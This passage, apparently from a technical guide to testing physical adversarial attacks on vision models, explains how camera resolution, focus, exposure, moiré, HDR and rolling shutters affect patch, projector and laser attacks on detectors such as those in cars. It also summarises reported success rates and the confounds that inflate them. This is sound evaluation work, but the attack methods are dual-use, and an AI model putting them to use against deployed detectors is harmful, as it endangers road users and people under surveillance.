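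If the software crops a 640-pixel-wide piece from the frame instead of shrinking the whole frame, the patch keeps its 55 or 115 pixels, so the difference in resolution remains. Online vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, may also resize the image themselves. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) reports that when a user sends a whole image, some of its detail never reaches the model, and that models differ in how often they then give a confident wrong answer. The most useful figure to report is therefore the patch's width in pixels at the model's input.

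The resizing filter matters too. Shrinking an image from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 turns each three-by-three block into one pixel, and a good filter uses all nine values. The image library Pillow does this by widening its filters as the image shrinks, according to *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026), and so do PyTorch and JAX with anti-aliasing switched on. OpenCV's bicubic and Lanczos filters keep a fixed width, so at a reduction of exactly three, with the usual alignment, they copy only the middle pixel of each block. OpenCV's area mode averages all nine.

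Image libraries can give different results for the same nominal resizing method. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) shrank an artificial test image with the nearest-neighbour method, and the result was entirely black in Pillow and entirely white in OpenCV. The difference is rarely so visible in ordinary photographs, but a tester comparing cameras should still use the same library, version and filter throughout.

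### Lost detail and false detail

The point spread function, which describes how the camera blurs a single point of light, sets a first limit on detail. Stripes much wider than the blur stay almost unchanged, while much narrower ones blend into grey. The blur usually grows towards the corners of the frame, so the patch should stay in the same part of the frame in every photograph.

Resizing also hides some of this blur. A blur spot three pixels wide shrinks to about half a pixel when a 4,032-pixel frame is resized to 640 pixels, and to one pixel when the original frame is 1,920 pixels.

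The sensor then samples the blurred image at regular intervals. To record stripes correctly, it needs more than two pixels for each pair of light and dark stripes. According to TU Dresden's *Camera Test Instructions*, finer detail appears as coarser detail instead of simply disappearing, an effect called aliasing.

Suppose the 40 cm patch carries 50 pairs of vertical black and white stripes. Recording them takes at least two pixels per pair, or 100 pixels across the patch. The patch spans only 55 pixels in the 1,920-pixel frame, so the camera records five broad false bands, the difference between 55 and 50. In the 4,032-pixel frame it spans 115 pixels, which is just enough to record the real stripes. If a good filter then shrinks both photographs to 640 pixels, it averages the real stripes in the second to grey but keeps the false bands in the first, because each is still nearly four pixels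 wide. The model can therefore receive two different patterns even after resizing has equalised the pixel counts.

The false bands would be faint in this example. Each pixel averages the light over its area, which removes about 90% of the stripes' contrast, and the lens removes more. But a Bayer sensor samples red and blue only at every second pixel, so even the 4,032-pixel camera may record faint coloured bands, depending on its demosaicing.

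Some cameras have an anti-aliasing filter in front of the sensor, which blurs the light slightly to remove detail too fine for the pixels. Two cameras with the same pixel count can therefore alias differently.

| Cause | What it removes | What it can invent |
|---|---|---|
| Lens blur | Detail finer than the point spread function | Little |
| Poor focus | Progressively coarser detail as focus gets worse | Stripes with light and dark swapped |
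| Anti-aliasing filter | Detail near or beyond the sensor's limit | Little |
| Sampling by the sensor | Some contrast in fine detail, by averaging over each pixel | Broad bands from stripes too fine to record |
| Resizing | Fine detail, if the filter averages | Broad bands, if the filter skips pixels |

Modest blur can weaken an attack. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) applied a three-by-three Gaussian blur to a patch to imitate poor focus or a smudged lens, and the patch's success rate fell markedly. Changing the patch's colours while keeping its texture made almost no difference, which suggests that, for this patch at least, fine texture mattered much more than exact colour.

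### Focus

A lens focuses sharply at only one distance. It spreads a point at any other distance into a disc, called the circle of confusion, and the depth of field is the range of distances over which this disc is too small to matter. Measured on the patch itself, the disc's diameter is

$$b = A\,\frac{|D - D_f|}{D_f}$$

where $A$ is the diameter of the lens opening, $D$ the distance to the patch and $D_f$ the distance at which the camera is focused.

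A phone with a sensor 5 mm wide and a 70-degree view has an opening of about 2 mm at f/1.8. A full-size camera with the same view and f-number has one of about 14 mm. With the patch at 10 metres, their blur is:

| Camera focuses at | Blur on the patch, phone | Blur on the patch, full-size camera |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m (the background) | 1.6 mm | 11 mm |
| 1 m (something in front) | 18 mm | 129 mm |

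Each pixel of the 640-pixel input covers about 22 mm of the patch. Focusing on the background therefore does little harm at this distance, however far away the background is, because focusing beyond the patch cannot produce a blur disc wider than the lens opening. Focusing too near has no such limit, and with the full-size camera it blurs the patch over a third of its width.

Small patches at close range are more sensitive to focus errors. If a phone photographs a 5 cm sticker on a cup half a metre away but focuses on a wall three metres away, the blur on the sticker is 1.7 mm wide. Each pixel of the model's input covers 1.1 mm at that distance, so the pattern is visibly softer in the input.

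Autofocus can also "hunt", moving the lens back and forth without settling, particularly in dim light or on a surface with little contrast. A tester who takes frames from a video may then get a mix of sharp and blurred ones. This is more likely with a plain control patch, which has few edges, than with an adversarial patch.

To keep the camera focused at the patch's distance, the tester can put a test chart where the patch will be, let the camera focus on it, and lock the focus before swapping in the patch. On a phone with several lenses, the tester should also lock the choice of lens, since some phones switch automatically at close range or in dim light. With a fixed-focus camera, the tester can still use the chart to check whether the patch will be within the depth of field.

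Imatest, which makes image-testing software, explains in *Getting Started with Image Quality Testing* that measuring a camera's resolution begins with photographing a chart that has sharp black-and-white edges, tilted a few degrees from the pixel grid. A simple measure of blur is the number of pixels the image takes to go from 10% to 90% of the brightness step across an edge. I would photograph the chart several times at the start, again at the end, and after any change of zoom or distance. If the edge has widened by half a pixel or more at the model's input, I would treat the photographs from before and after the change as separate tests.

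### Patches at a distance

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that a car would misread an altered stop sign only within a small range of distances, because the pattern's effect depends on how large it appears to the camera. Newer patches work over wider ranges, but distance still weakens them. When *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested a printed patch with an iPhone 16 Pro, the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres.

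Detectors also miss small objects that carry no patch, and an attack can get the credit. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed clean and patched stop signs with an iPhone 12 Pro Max. These are their results for one attack on YOLOv2, an older detector:

| Distance | Clean sign missed | Patched sign missed |
|---|---|---|
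| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m | 100% | 100% |

One study counts every missed patched sign as a success, even if the detector also misses a clean sign at that distance, and reports an average attack success rate of 71.2% over nine distance bands. Clean signs would score 66.4% by the same count. Beyond 10 metres, the patch did not make the detector miss more signs. Testers should therefore find the distance at which the detector stops finding clean signs with each camera, and exclude results beyond it from the average.

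According to the same paper, many attackers choose the sizes they optimise for by sampling the sign's width in pixels uniformly, which gives too much weight to close-ups. A camera on a car approaching at constant speed records twice as many frames while the sign grows from 20 to 40 pixels wide as it does while the sign grows from 40 to 80.

*Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the weakness of adversarial patches at long range to how attackers simulate distance. They usually shrink the digital patch to match the person's size in the image and paste it in, which leaves out the effects of the air, the camera's blur and its later processing. The error grows with distance because the camera's blur stays the same size on the sensor while the patch's image gets smaller. A blur two pixels wide is 1% of the width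 of a patch that spans 200 pixels, but 10% of one that spans 20.

Their replacement, the distant-image converter, has three stages. The first mixes the patch's colours with the colour of the sky:

$$I_d = I e^{-\beta d} + P_{sky}\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $I$ is the original image, $d$ the distance, $P_{sky}$ the sky's colour, and $\beta$ a rate that depends on how hazy the air is.

The second stage imitates the camera by blurring the image over a disc, as an anti-aliasing filter would, and then averaging it over squares, as the sensor's pixels would. To shrink an image tenfold, the converter applies a blur ten times as wide as the real one before it reduces the number of pixels, because shrinking first would create false detail through aliasing.

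The third stage applies eight adjustments that cameras commonly make, including sharpening, contrast, saturation and colour temperature. The converter has only 15 adjustable parameters, which Cheng and colleagues fitted using photographs of printed images taken at seven distances from 4 to 40 metres, on five days.

In the physical test, people held a 72 by 50 cm printed patch between 3.5 and 41 metres from a Xiaomi phone. The average ASR against the detector YOLOv5 was 74%, compared with 5% for a random patch. This ASR also counts every missed person, but few of the misses would have happened anyway, since the random patch reached only 5%. Patterns optimised without the converter reached 22%. Adding the converter raised this to 65%, and a method for making the patch work at both short and long distances raised it to 74%.

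That method was necessary because only a patch's coarse shapes remain visible at long range, and those that work there may not work close up. It uses the coarse shapes mostly for distant views and the fine texture for near ones. Some of the conflict remained. In a further test at other distances, the ASR was about 40% at 5 and 9 metres but at least 93% between 15 and 28 metres.

The experiments don't show how much of the rise in ASR from 22% to 65% came from the camera stage, because Cheng and colleagues tested the stages separately only by how closely the converted images matched real photographs. The camera stage made the images more realistic. The average error was 0.11 with the full converter, 0.12 without the third stage, 0.13 without the third stage or the camera stage, and 0.14 without any of the three.

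Greater random variation could not replace the converter. Making the colour and noise changes in expectation over transformation (EOT) three and ten times as strong lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 22% to 10% and 8%, respectively. The finished patch also worked on two other phones, a Huawei (68%) and an Oppo (72%), so its success was not specific to the Xiaomi's camera.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* takes a simpler approach to the same problem. It builds the patch from small areas of uniform colour, because shrinking a patch mixes neighbouring colours. The method groups nearby pixels of similar colour into clusters, gives each cluster one colour, and adjusts the colours and cluster boundaries throughout the optimisation.

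In digital tests on YOLOv2, the best clustered patch cut average precision to 16%, compared with 25% for an established patch and 92% for random pixels. Clustering a patch after optimising it cut average precision only to 31%. In physical tests from 2 to 9 metres, the clustered patches beat the established one at most distances, though every patch tended to become less effective as the camera moved away.

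This is reasonable evidence that the clustered patches are better, but weaker evidence that surviving rescaling is the reason, because no experiment changes only the scale. The best patch also has 3,600 clusters, or roughly 60 across. In the example at the start of this section, a patch 10 metres away is 18 pixels wide, so each pixel would mix about 11 clusters. Each cluster would fill a whole pixel only within about 3 metres.

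### Moiré from monitors

The testers showed the clustered patches on a screen, which let them change patterns without moving anything. But a screen is a fine grid of pixels, and photographing it with a camera sensor, which is also a grid, can produce moiré, meaning stripes, ripples or coloured waves that are in neither the pattern nor the scene. Sun, Yu and Wang (2018) note in *Moiré Photo Restoration Using Multiresolution Convolutional Neural Networks* that a slight change in distance or camera angle can alter the moiré dramatically.

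Moiré in photographs of a monitor depends on the camera's distance from the screen. At one metre, each pixel of the 4,032-pixel camera covers about 0.35 mm. If the monitor's pixels are 0.31 mm apart, the two grids move in and out of alignment about every eight camera pixels, which can produce bands of that width. At 90 cm the grids match almost exactly and the bands become too wide to notice. By five metres, each camera pixel averages over five or six screen pixels, and little moiré should remain. An outdoor LED display with lamps 5 mm apart can also produce moiré at 14 metres.

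Moiré also varies with the sensor's pixel density, the lens's focal length and the arrangement of the screen's pixels (*UniDemoiré*, 2025). Two cameras in the same position can therefore record different false patterns from the same screen.

Moiré patterns may cause a model to make errors. In *Moiré Attack (MA)*, Niu, Guo and Wang (2021) photographed four displays with three cameras, and a classifier misclassified some of the photographs. They give no error rate for this test, and they compared the photographs with the original digital files, so changes in colour or exposure could explain some of the errors.

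The simplest check is to show a plain, light grey patch on the monitor. Any bands in the photograph come from the equipment. Black is a poor choice, because Sun and colleagues found that dark colours show the least moiré. The tester can then move the camera a few centimetres or turn it slightly. The real pattern shifts with the view, while moiré changes shape or spacing. A Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into stripes of different widths, may also reveal moiré as isolated peaks that the displayed image does not have. This method is less reliable for printed clothing. *Fabric Image Demoiréing Benchmark from Synthesis to Restoration* (2026) found that moiré from fabric spreads over a wider range of frequencies than moiré from screens.

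The tester should repeat the check on the resized image, because resizing with a filter that skips pixels can create new moiré from a screen grid that the camera recorded correctly. Flicker can also cause bands, which Imatest suggests looking for in a phone's camera preview. Unlike moiré, flicker bands change with the shutter speed.

Imatest recommends avoiding moiré by keeping the screen to no more than a quarter to a third of the frame's width. It also warns users to check that the camera has focused on such a small target. If moiré bands persist, testing a printed copy of the patch will show whether they affected the result.

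### Scratches and wear

Two cameras of the same model can also differ because one has a damaged lens. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied how scratches on a lens or its protective cover affect models that estimate distance from a single picture. A scratch scatters light from a small, bright source, such as a headlight, into a streak across the image.

Their largest effects came from scratches designed as attacks, which in simulation made vehicles seem up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. Random scratches are a better guide to ordinary wear. They shifted the average distance estimates of three depth models by 3% to 8% at night and 1% to 3% by day. The estimates of three 3D object detectors shifted by no more than 1.3%. These are averages over many scratches, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out, and a single scratch could have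 a larger effect.

For the physical test, He and colleagues filmed an approaching car with two synchronised cameras, one behind a clean cover and the other behind a cover engraved with a designed scratch. In the strongest case, the estimated distance rose from about 20 to about 26 metres. With the car's lights off at night, the same scratched cover changed the estimates by less than 2% on average.

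With clean covers on both cameras, their estimates at night still differed by 3.3% with one model and 5.7% with another, probably because the cameras saw the headlights from slightly different angles. A difference of that size is therefore not enough to show that a lens is damaged. Swapping the covers helps to separate the effect of a scratch from that of the viewing angle, because the scratch's effect will move with the cover. To check for a scratch on the lens itself, a tester can photograph a small lamp in a dark room with each camera in exactly the same position and compare the streaks.

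## Exposure, white balance and tone

A camera can brighten a picture by exposing the sensor for longer, opening the aperture wider, or raising the gain. Photographers measure all three in stops. Each extra stop doubles the signal whichever method is used, but the side effects on a patch differ.

| One extra stop from | Side effect |
|---|---|
| Longer exposure | Twice as much motion blur |
| Wider aperture | More blur at distances other than the focused one |
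| Higher gain | More visible noise, and clipping at a lower light level |

If the camera halves the exposure time and doubles the gain, the picture is as bright as before but is made from half as many photons. A pixel that collected 2,000 electrons with a random variation of 2.2% now collects 1,000 with a variation of 3.2%.

*SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) recorded the exposure times that a webcam set automatically at five light levels. They ranged from 9 milliseconds at 600 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) to 33 milliseconds at 120 lux, the level in a slightly dimmed lecture theatre. Between 600 and 300 lux, the exposure time was almost exactly inversely proportional to the light. By the same rule, the webcam would have needed 45 milliseconds at 120 lux, but 33 is the longest exposure possible at the usual 30 frames per second. The webcam presumably made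 up the difference with gain.

A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 46 mm during a 33-millisecond exposure and 13 mm during a 9-millisecond one. In the previous section's example, each pixel of the model's input covers 22 mm of a patch 10 metres away, so the longer exposure smears the pattern over about two pixels and the shorter one over about half a pixel. Because automatic exposure can lengthen in dim light, dimming the room can blur the fine detail of a patch worn by a moving person even if the tester doesn't change the camera's settings.

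### What one stop does to contrast

Under a simple gamma curve with an exponent of 2.2, doubling the light changes a pixel value $v$ to

$$v' = \min\left(255,\; 2^{1/2.2}\, v\right) \approx \min(255,\; 1.37\,v)$$

A mid-grey area of a patch rises in value from 128 to about 175. A light area would rise from 230 to 315, but it clips at 255. The contrast between them therefore falls from 102 to 80, whereas without clipping it would have risen to 140.

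The table adds a darker pair of areas and the effect of one stop less light.

| Areas of the patch | Normal exposure | One stop more | One stop less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey and light | 128 and 230 (contrast 102) | 175 and 255 (80) | 93 and 168 (75) |
| Dark and mid-dark | 40 and 90 (contrast 50) | 55 and 123 (68) | 29 and 66 (37) |

An extra stop of exposure weakens the light pattern and strengthens the dark one, so a comparison of two patches at a single exposure can favour whichever patch suits that exposure.

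Many real tone curves flatten the highlights gradually, so the light area might end up at 245 instead of clipping. Some cameras also apply local tone mapping, which adjusts regions separately, brightening dark ones and darkening bright ones. The same ink can then produce different pixel values on a black coat and on a white shirt. A tester can measure the curve by photographing a strip of printed greys next to the patch at each exposure.

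### How a patch shifts the exposure and the colours

Suppose a camera adjusts its exposure until the average brightness of the area it meters reaches a fixed target. The scene reflects 20% of the light on average, a dark patch reflects 5%, and a light patch reflects 80%. The table shows how far each patch shifts the exposure of the whole picture. The first two rows assume a patch 40 cm square, a widescreen frame and a 70-degree field of view.

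| What the camera meters | Patch's share of that area | Dark patch | Light patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame, patch at 10 m | 0.15% | under 0.01 stops | under 0.01 stops |
| Whole frame, patch at 1 m | 14.5% | +0.2 stops | −0.5 stops |
| A small central region | 50% | +0.7 stops | −1.3 stops |

A distant patch barely changes the exposure when the camera meters the whole frame. The effect is greatest at close range, or when the camera meters the centre and the patch is there. A light patch in the last row darkens the wearer's face by more than a stop, which could make a detector miss the person whatever the patch's pattern.

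A patch's effect on white balance depends on its average colour, not on how vivid it is. In a grey-world camera, a large dull brown patch shifts the image's colours, but a patch of bright reds, greens and blues that average to grey does not. The reddish patch in the first section's example shifted the red channel by about a quarter of a stop.

The plain and random control patches cause similar shifts to the adversarial one if they reflect the same average light. To match the plain patch, the tester has to convert the adversarial design's file values to linear light, average them and convert the result back. Averaging the file values directly can make the patch too dark, because under the same gamma curve a value of 128 represents only 22% of the light of 255. For example, a design that is half black and half white reflects about half the light on an ideal printer. The matching grey is 186,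 but direct averaging gives 128, which is more than a stop darker.

A grey card near the edge of the frame shows whether the camera has reacted to a patch. A change of exposure multiplies the card's red, green and blue values by about the same factor, while a change of white balance multiplies them by different factors. The card should stay in place for every photograph, including those without a patch, because it affects the metering too.

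### Locked and automatic settings

Locking the camera's settings isolates the effect of the attack. Automatic settings are closer to normal use, in which the camera also reacts to the patch. Researchers should report results for both.

For the locked photographs, the tester can let the camera settle on the scene without a patch, lock the exposure time, gain and white balance, and then photograph all four conditions. If the lighting changes, the camera has to settle and be locked again, since a white balance locked in daylight makes a lamp-lit room look orange. The tester can also repeat the series one stop higher and one stop lower, because a single locked exposure may favour the pattern by chance. Local tone mapping can still change when the exposure is locked, and the grey strip can show when it does.

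For photographs taken with automatic settings, the tester should wait for the camera to finish adjusting after each change of patch, then record the exposure time and gain it used. Many cameras store these values in the image file.

| Locked | Automatic | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The attack does not depend on the camera's reaction. |
| Works | Fails | The pattern can fool the model, but the camera's adjustments weaken it in normal use. |
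| Fails | Works | The camera's reaction to the patch helps the attack or causes the whole effect. |
| Fails | Fails | The attack does not work on this camera at the exposures tested. |

A difference between results at automatic and locked settings is meaningful only if it is larger than the variation between repeated frames. To find its cause, the tester can lock the camera at the settings it chose automatically with the patch in view, then remove the patch and take another photograph. If the model also fails to detect the unpatched person, the exposure or colour shift is enough to explain the failure, and the pattern may have contributed nothing. If the model detects the unpatched person but not the patched one, the pattern matters at those settings, and the exposure in the original locked test probably made the pattern less effective.

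When results with automatic and locked camera settings differ, the automatic result better indicates the risk for an installed camera. The result with locked settings is better evidence about the pattern and is easier for other laboratories to reproduce.

### Projected light

An attacker with a projector changes the light in the scene, so the camera's reaction is harder to avoid. Lovisotto and colleagues projected patterns onto a real stop sign 60 cm wide. To predict how each projected colour would look, they first projected a series of plain colours onto the sign and filmed it with a webcam.

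The researchers found that the webcam took several frames to settle after each colour change, so they left ten frames without any projection between colours to let it readjust to the unaltered sign. The webcam also raised its gain in dim light, which made pixel values vary from frame to frame even though nothing moved. They reduced this noise by taking the median of each pixel over ten frames, which cuts ordinary random noise by a factor of two to three.

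Both precautions are useful for measuring colours, but a model in a car receives single, noisy frames. If a projector has just switched on, the camera will still be adjusting during some of those frames. Tests of projected attacks should report results for these early frames separately.

To test the attack, Lovisotto and colleagues filmed the sign with an iPhone X from 1 to 12 metres away. The table shows the share of frames in which each model failed to find a stop sign. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN are object detectors, while GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN classify cropped images of signs. The contrast column is calculated from the projector's output of about 800 lux on the sign, assuming that black areas of the projected image add no light.

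| Room light | Brightest to darkest light on the sign | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 to 1 | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 180 lux | 5.4 to 1 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 3.7 to 1 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
| 440 lux | 2.8 to 1 | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
| 600 lux | 2.3 to 1 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

These rates also count frames in which the model would have missed the sign without any projection, so they are not attack success rates (ASR) in the usual sense. Such misses were rare at 180 lux, except for a few by LISA-CNN. The same paper's comparison of defences gives somewhat different rates for the two classifiers, such as 69.1% instead of 57.5% for LISA-CNN at 600 lux.

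Much of the decline happens before the light reaches the camera. Room light brightens the dark parts of the projection and lowers its contrast ratio. No exposure setting can restore that ratio, because exposure multiplies light and dark areas equally. But the phone's exposure and noise presumably changed with the room light too, and Lovisotto and colleagues optimised a new projection for each light level. Their results therefore cannot show how much of the decline came from the camera.

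In a road test shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux, they filmed from a moving car at 240 frames per second, which limits each exposure to about 4 milliseconds, an eighth of the webcam's at the same light level. The projections they had optimised indoors still hid the sign from the two classifiers in every frame and from the two detectors in more than 77% of frames. This is some evidence that the attack tolerated a large change in camera settings, at least in dim light.

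The four models are old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current detectors. Newer projection studies have focused on subtler patterns and more camera positions. *CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten objects from seven camera positions or zoom settings. Its projections made three classifiers mislabel the objects in 82% of cases on average, compared with 65% for an earlier method. The paper gives the angles and focal lengths but no exposure or white-balance settings, so another laboratory could not reproduce those settings.

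Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, used a Canon EOS 600D camera and waited 200 milliseconds after projecting each pattern before taking the picture. From 20 new viewpoints per scene, their projections caused a wrong label in 75% of cases, compared with 57% for the method from Li and colleagues. They model the camera as

$$\hat{I} = \mathrm{clamp}\left((L_{out} + L_{amb})^{1/\gamma_c},\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

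where $L_{out}$ is the projector's light reflected from the object, $L_{amb}$ the remaining light, and $\gamma_c$ the exponent of the camera's gamma curve. The clamp is clipping. The equation has no term for an exposure that changes with the projection, so it fits a camera with constant settings.

That may be a reasonable simplification for such faint projections, which would barely affect the metering. The image-quality figures in *VIPA* imply that the projection changed pixel values by only about 2.6 levels out of 255 (root mean square), whereas an exposure drift of a tenth of a stop changes a mid-grey pixel by about 4 levels. Classifiers tolerate a uniform drift much better than an optimised pattern, but testers should lock the exposure before measuring how visible the projection is.

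### Pulsed light and high dynamic range

Some attacks with light work only if the camera forms its image in a particular way. One such property is temporal high dynamic range (HDR), in which the camera takes several exposures of different lengths and merges them. A standard way to estimate the scene's brightness at one pixel is

$$\hat{E} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, I_j / \Delta t_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $I_j$ is the reading in exposure $j$, $\Delta t_j$ is its length, and $w_j$ is the weight the camera gives it. Each $I_j / \Delta t_j$ is a separate estimate of the same brightness, so the method assumes that the light stays constant.

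If three equally weighted exposures each give a brightness estimate of 10, and a lamp flash raises one of them to 40, the average rises to 20. Tone mapping may then darken the picture to compensate for the brief increase in brightness. The flash may instead clip that exposure, so the camera discards it and relies on exposures that are too dark.

*Lights, Camera, Attack* (September 2026) tested this weakness by shining pulsed light at seven cameras in a dim room. The controls were steady light of the same measured strength and flashes at random intervals. The table shows the share of frames that lost at least half, or at least four fifths, of their brightness relative to each control.

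| Camera | Half, against steady light | Four fifths, against steady light | Half, against random flashes | Four fifths, against random flashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.1% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.7% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 0% | 19.7% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
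| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 27.0% | 1.0% | 30.3% | 6.3% |

These figures measure brightness, not attack success rate. Compared with steady light, the main effect on the Kodak and the AI Camera was a brighter picture. The onn camera lost contrast in parts of the frame. On the iPhone, the median frame was brighter than under steady light even though half the frames were nearly black, so an average over the video would have hidden the failure.

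The clearest evidence that the timing of the light matters comes from tests on the Wyze surveillance camera. Steady light and random flashes both brightened its picture, while the pulsed light left it slightly darker than with no added light. The camera also switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with pulsed light, but in none of the ten trials with either control.

The HQ Camera merged no exposures, yet more than a quarter of its frames still lost at least half their brightness. Ordinary automatic exposure may therefore account for some of the darkening on the other cameras too. Comparing the same camera with HDR on and off would provide stronger evidence than comparing different models, although many cameras do not offer the choice. In the paper's simulation, where the merging process is visible, discarding the corrupted exposure before merging reduced the median brightness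 error from 60% to 13%.

The effect faded quickly as the room got brighter. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness was about 60 levels in darkness but only 6 at 27 lux and 5 at 239 lux. In simulated daylight it stayed below about 8% even at the closest distance.

The paper also tested a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device, in a parked car. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and the device's screen stopped showing a driving path. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian, however, became brighter. The control was no added light, so the test does not separate the effect of the pulses' timing from the effect of glare from a bright lamp.

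The label "HDR" on a camera does not show whether it has the property the attack depends on. Google's HDR+ merges frames with the same short exposure, and so does an optional mode on the Raspberry Pi 5. Some newer sensors record bright and dark areas at the same moment, using pixels of different sensitivity. According to the paper, the attack is unlikely to transfer directly to such sensors, but none were tested. HDR is also not always a weakness, since switching HDR on restored the detection in the earlier stop-sign demonstration with a laser.

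### Rolling shutters and flickering light

Most cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the image one after another. If a lamp flickers faster than people can see, different rows receive different amounts of light, and the photograph has stripes. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so the same flicker only changes the brightness of the whole frame.

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, lit objects with flickering coloured lamps so that the stripes would make a classifier choose a particular wrong label. The light added to row $r$ is proportional to the lamp's average brightness while the camera exposes that row:

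$$\bar{B}_r = \frac{1}{T}\int_{0}^{T} B(s_r + u)\,du$$

where $B$ is the lamp's brightness at a given moment, $s_r$ the moment when the row's exposure starts, $u$ the time since then, and $T$ the exposure time. A longer exposure averages the flicker over a longer period, which blurs the stripes.

The camera, a Samsung Galaxy S7, recorded 3,024 rows, starting each one about 10 microseconds after the one before. At an exposure of 1/2000 second, each row averages the light over the time in which about 50 rows start, or 2% of the picture's height. At 1/750 second the figure is 133 rows (4%), and at 1/250 second it is 400 rows (13%).

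In tests by Sayles and colleagues, about 94% of photographs taken at exposures of 1/750 second or shorter received the wrong label the attacker had chosen. The rate fell as exposure time increased, and the attack stopped working above 1/250 second. It also weakened as the room light became stronger relative to the attacker's lamps. When the camera moved around a coffee mug, the success rate was 84% at 1/2000 second and 72% at 1/750. Sayles and colleagues optimised a different light signal for each exposure, so an attacker would have to know or guess the camera's setting.

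Automatic exposure could defeat this attack in many rooms. The stripes stopped working at an exposure of 4 milliseconds, and the webcam from the projection study set 9 milliseconds at 600 lux and longer exposures in dimmer light. A phone with a wider aperture would use shorter exposures, and light from the attacker's lamps would shorten them further. Most of the tests by Sayles and colleagues used 1/2000 second, which admits about four stops less light than the webcam's 9 milliseconds. Their success rates apply to such short exposures, and they tested only one phone.

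In *They See Me Rollin'* (2021), Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues pointed a flickering laser at the camera instead of lighting the scene. This produced stripes in the images from all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, from cheap home cameras to an iPhone 7, but not from the one global-shutter camera. A laser can still dazzle a global-shutter camera, but it cannot produce stripes in the image.

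In their tests, longer exposures made the attack stronger. They used two exposures that a surveillance camera had set automatically, 32 microseconds on a sunny day and 200 on a cloudy day. With one of the more effective flicker settings, the stripes at 200 microseconds hid 82% of the objects one detector had found and 51% of those found by another. Fewer objects disappeared at 32 microseconds.

This is consistent with the results from Sayles and colleagues, because even 200 microseconds is less than half the shortest exposure they used. At very short exposures, the sensor collects too little of the laser's light for strong stripes, so a longer exposure helps. At long exposures, the stripes spread and merge, and Köhler and colleagues themselves expect fine stripes to become impossible in dim light. The attacks also have different aims, and hiding objects at random needs much less control over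 the stripes than producing a chosen label.

Köhler and colleagues measured the detection failures by adding recorded stripes to existing driving and surveillance videos, so the cameras that filmed those videos could not react to the laser. In the researchers' own recordings, automatic exposure and focus mostly did not respond to the attack, but the researchers could not rule out a response on other cameras.

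Ordinary lamps can also cause stripes in tests of printed patches. Many lamps flicker at twice the mains frequency, which is 100 times a second on a 50 Hz supply and 120 on a 60 Hz supply. Locking the exposure at 1/100 or 1/120 second, respectively, gives each image row one full cycle of light, and the stripes largely disappear. If the test needs a shorter exposure, daylight or a flicker-free lamp avoids the problem.

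## Demosaicing, denoising, sharpening and compression

A tester can isolate the effect of a camera's processing on a patch by photographing the scene once in RAW, running that file through several ISPs and codecs (methods of compressing pictures or video), and comparing the model's outputs. Every version starts from the same light, lens blur and sensor noise, so any difference in the outputs comes from the processing. Comparing two cameras, or two shots from one camera, can't isolate the processing because these other factors can differ too.

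The procedure has five steps:

1. Photograph the four conditions (no patch, plain, random and adversarial) in RAW with locked settings, taking several frames of each.
2. Convert every file with one baseline ISP and save the result as a PNG, a format that discards nothing.
3. Convert the files again with a single block changed, such as the demosaicing method.
4. Compress the baseline PNGs at several quality settings.
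5. Resize all the versions with the same filter, run the model, and record its internal scores as well as its answers.

A tester still needs several frames because one RAW file contains only one sample of the noise. The tester can simulate the ISP with open-source software such as fast-openISP, which Wei and colleagues used to generate training data for their attack.

In 2020, Cidon and colleagues ran an early version of this test, without an attack, on RAW photos of ordinary objects taken with an iPhone XR and a Galaxy S10.

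| What they changed | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 and 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| Software ISP (ImageMagick and Photoshop) | 54.8% and 50.0% | 14.1% |

The last row has the highest figure, 14.1%, even though it compares only two versions. But the two programs also differ in their default colours and tone, so the experiment does not show how much of the 14.1% came from demosaicing or noise reduction.

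Two phones with the same ISP would not necessarily produce the same results. When Cidon and colleagues converted both phones' RAW files with the same software, instability between the phones fell by only 11.5% of its previous value. The phones still had different lenses and sensors, and shots still varied from one to the next.

### What reprocessing cannot reproduce

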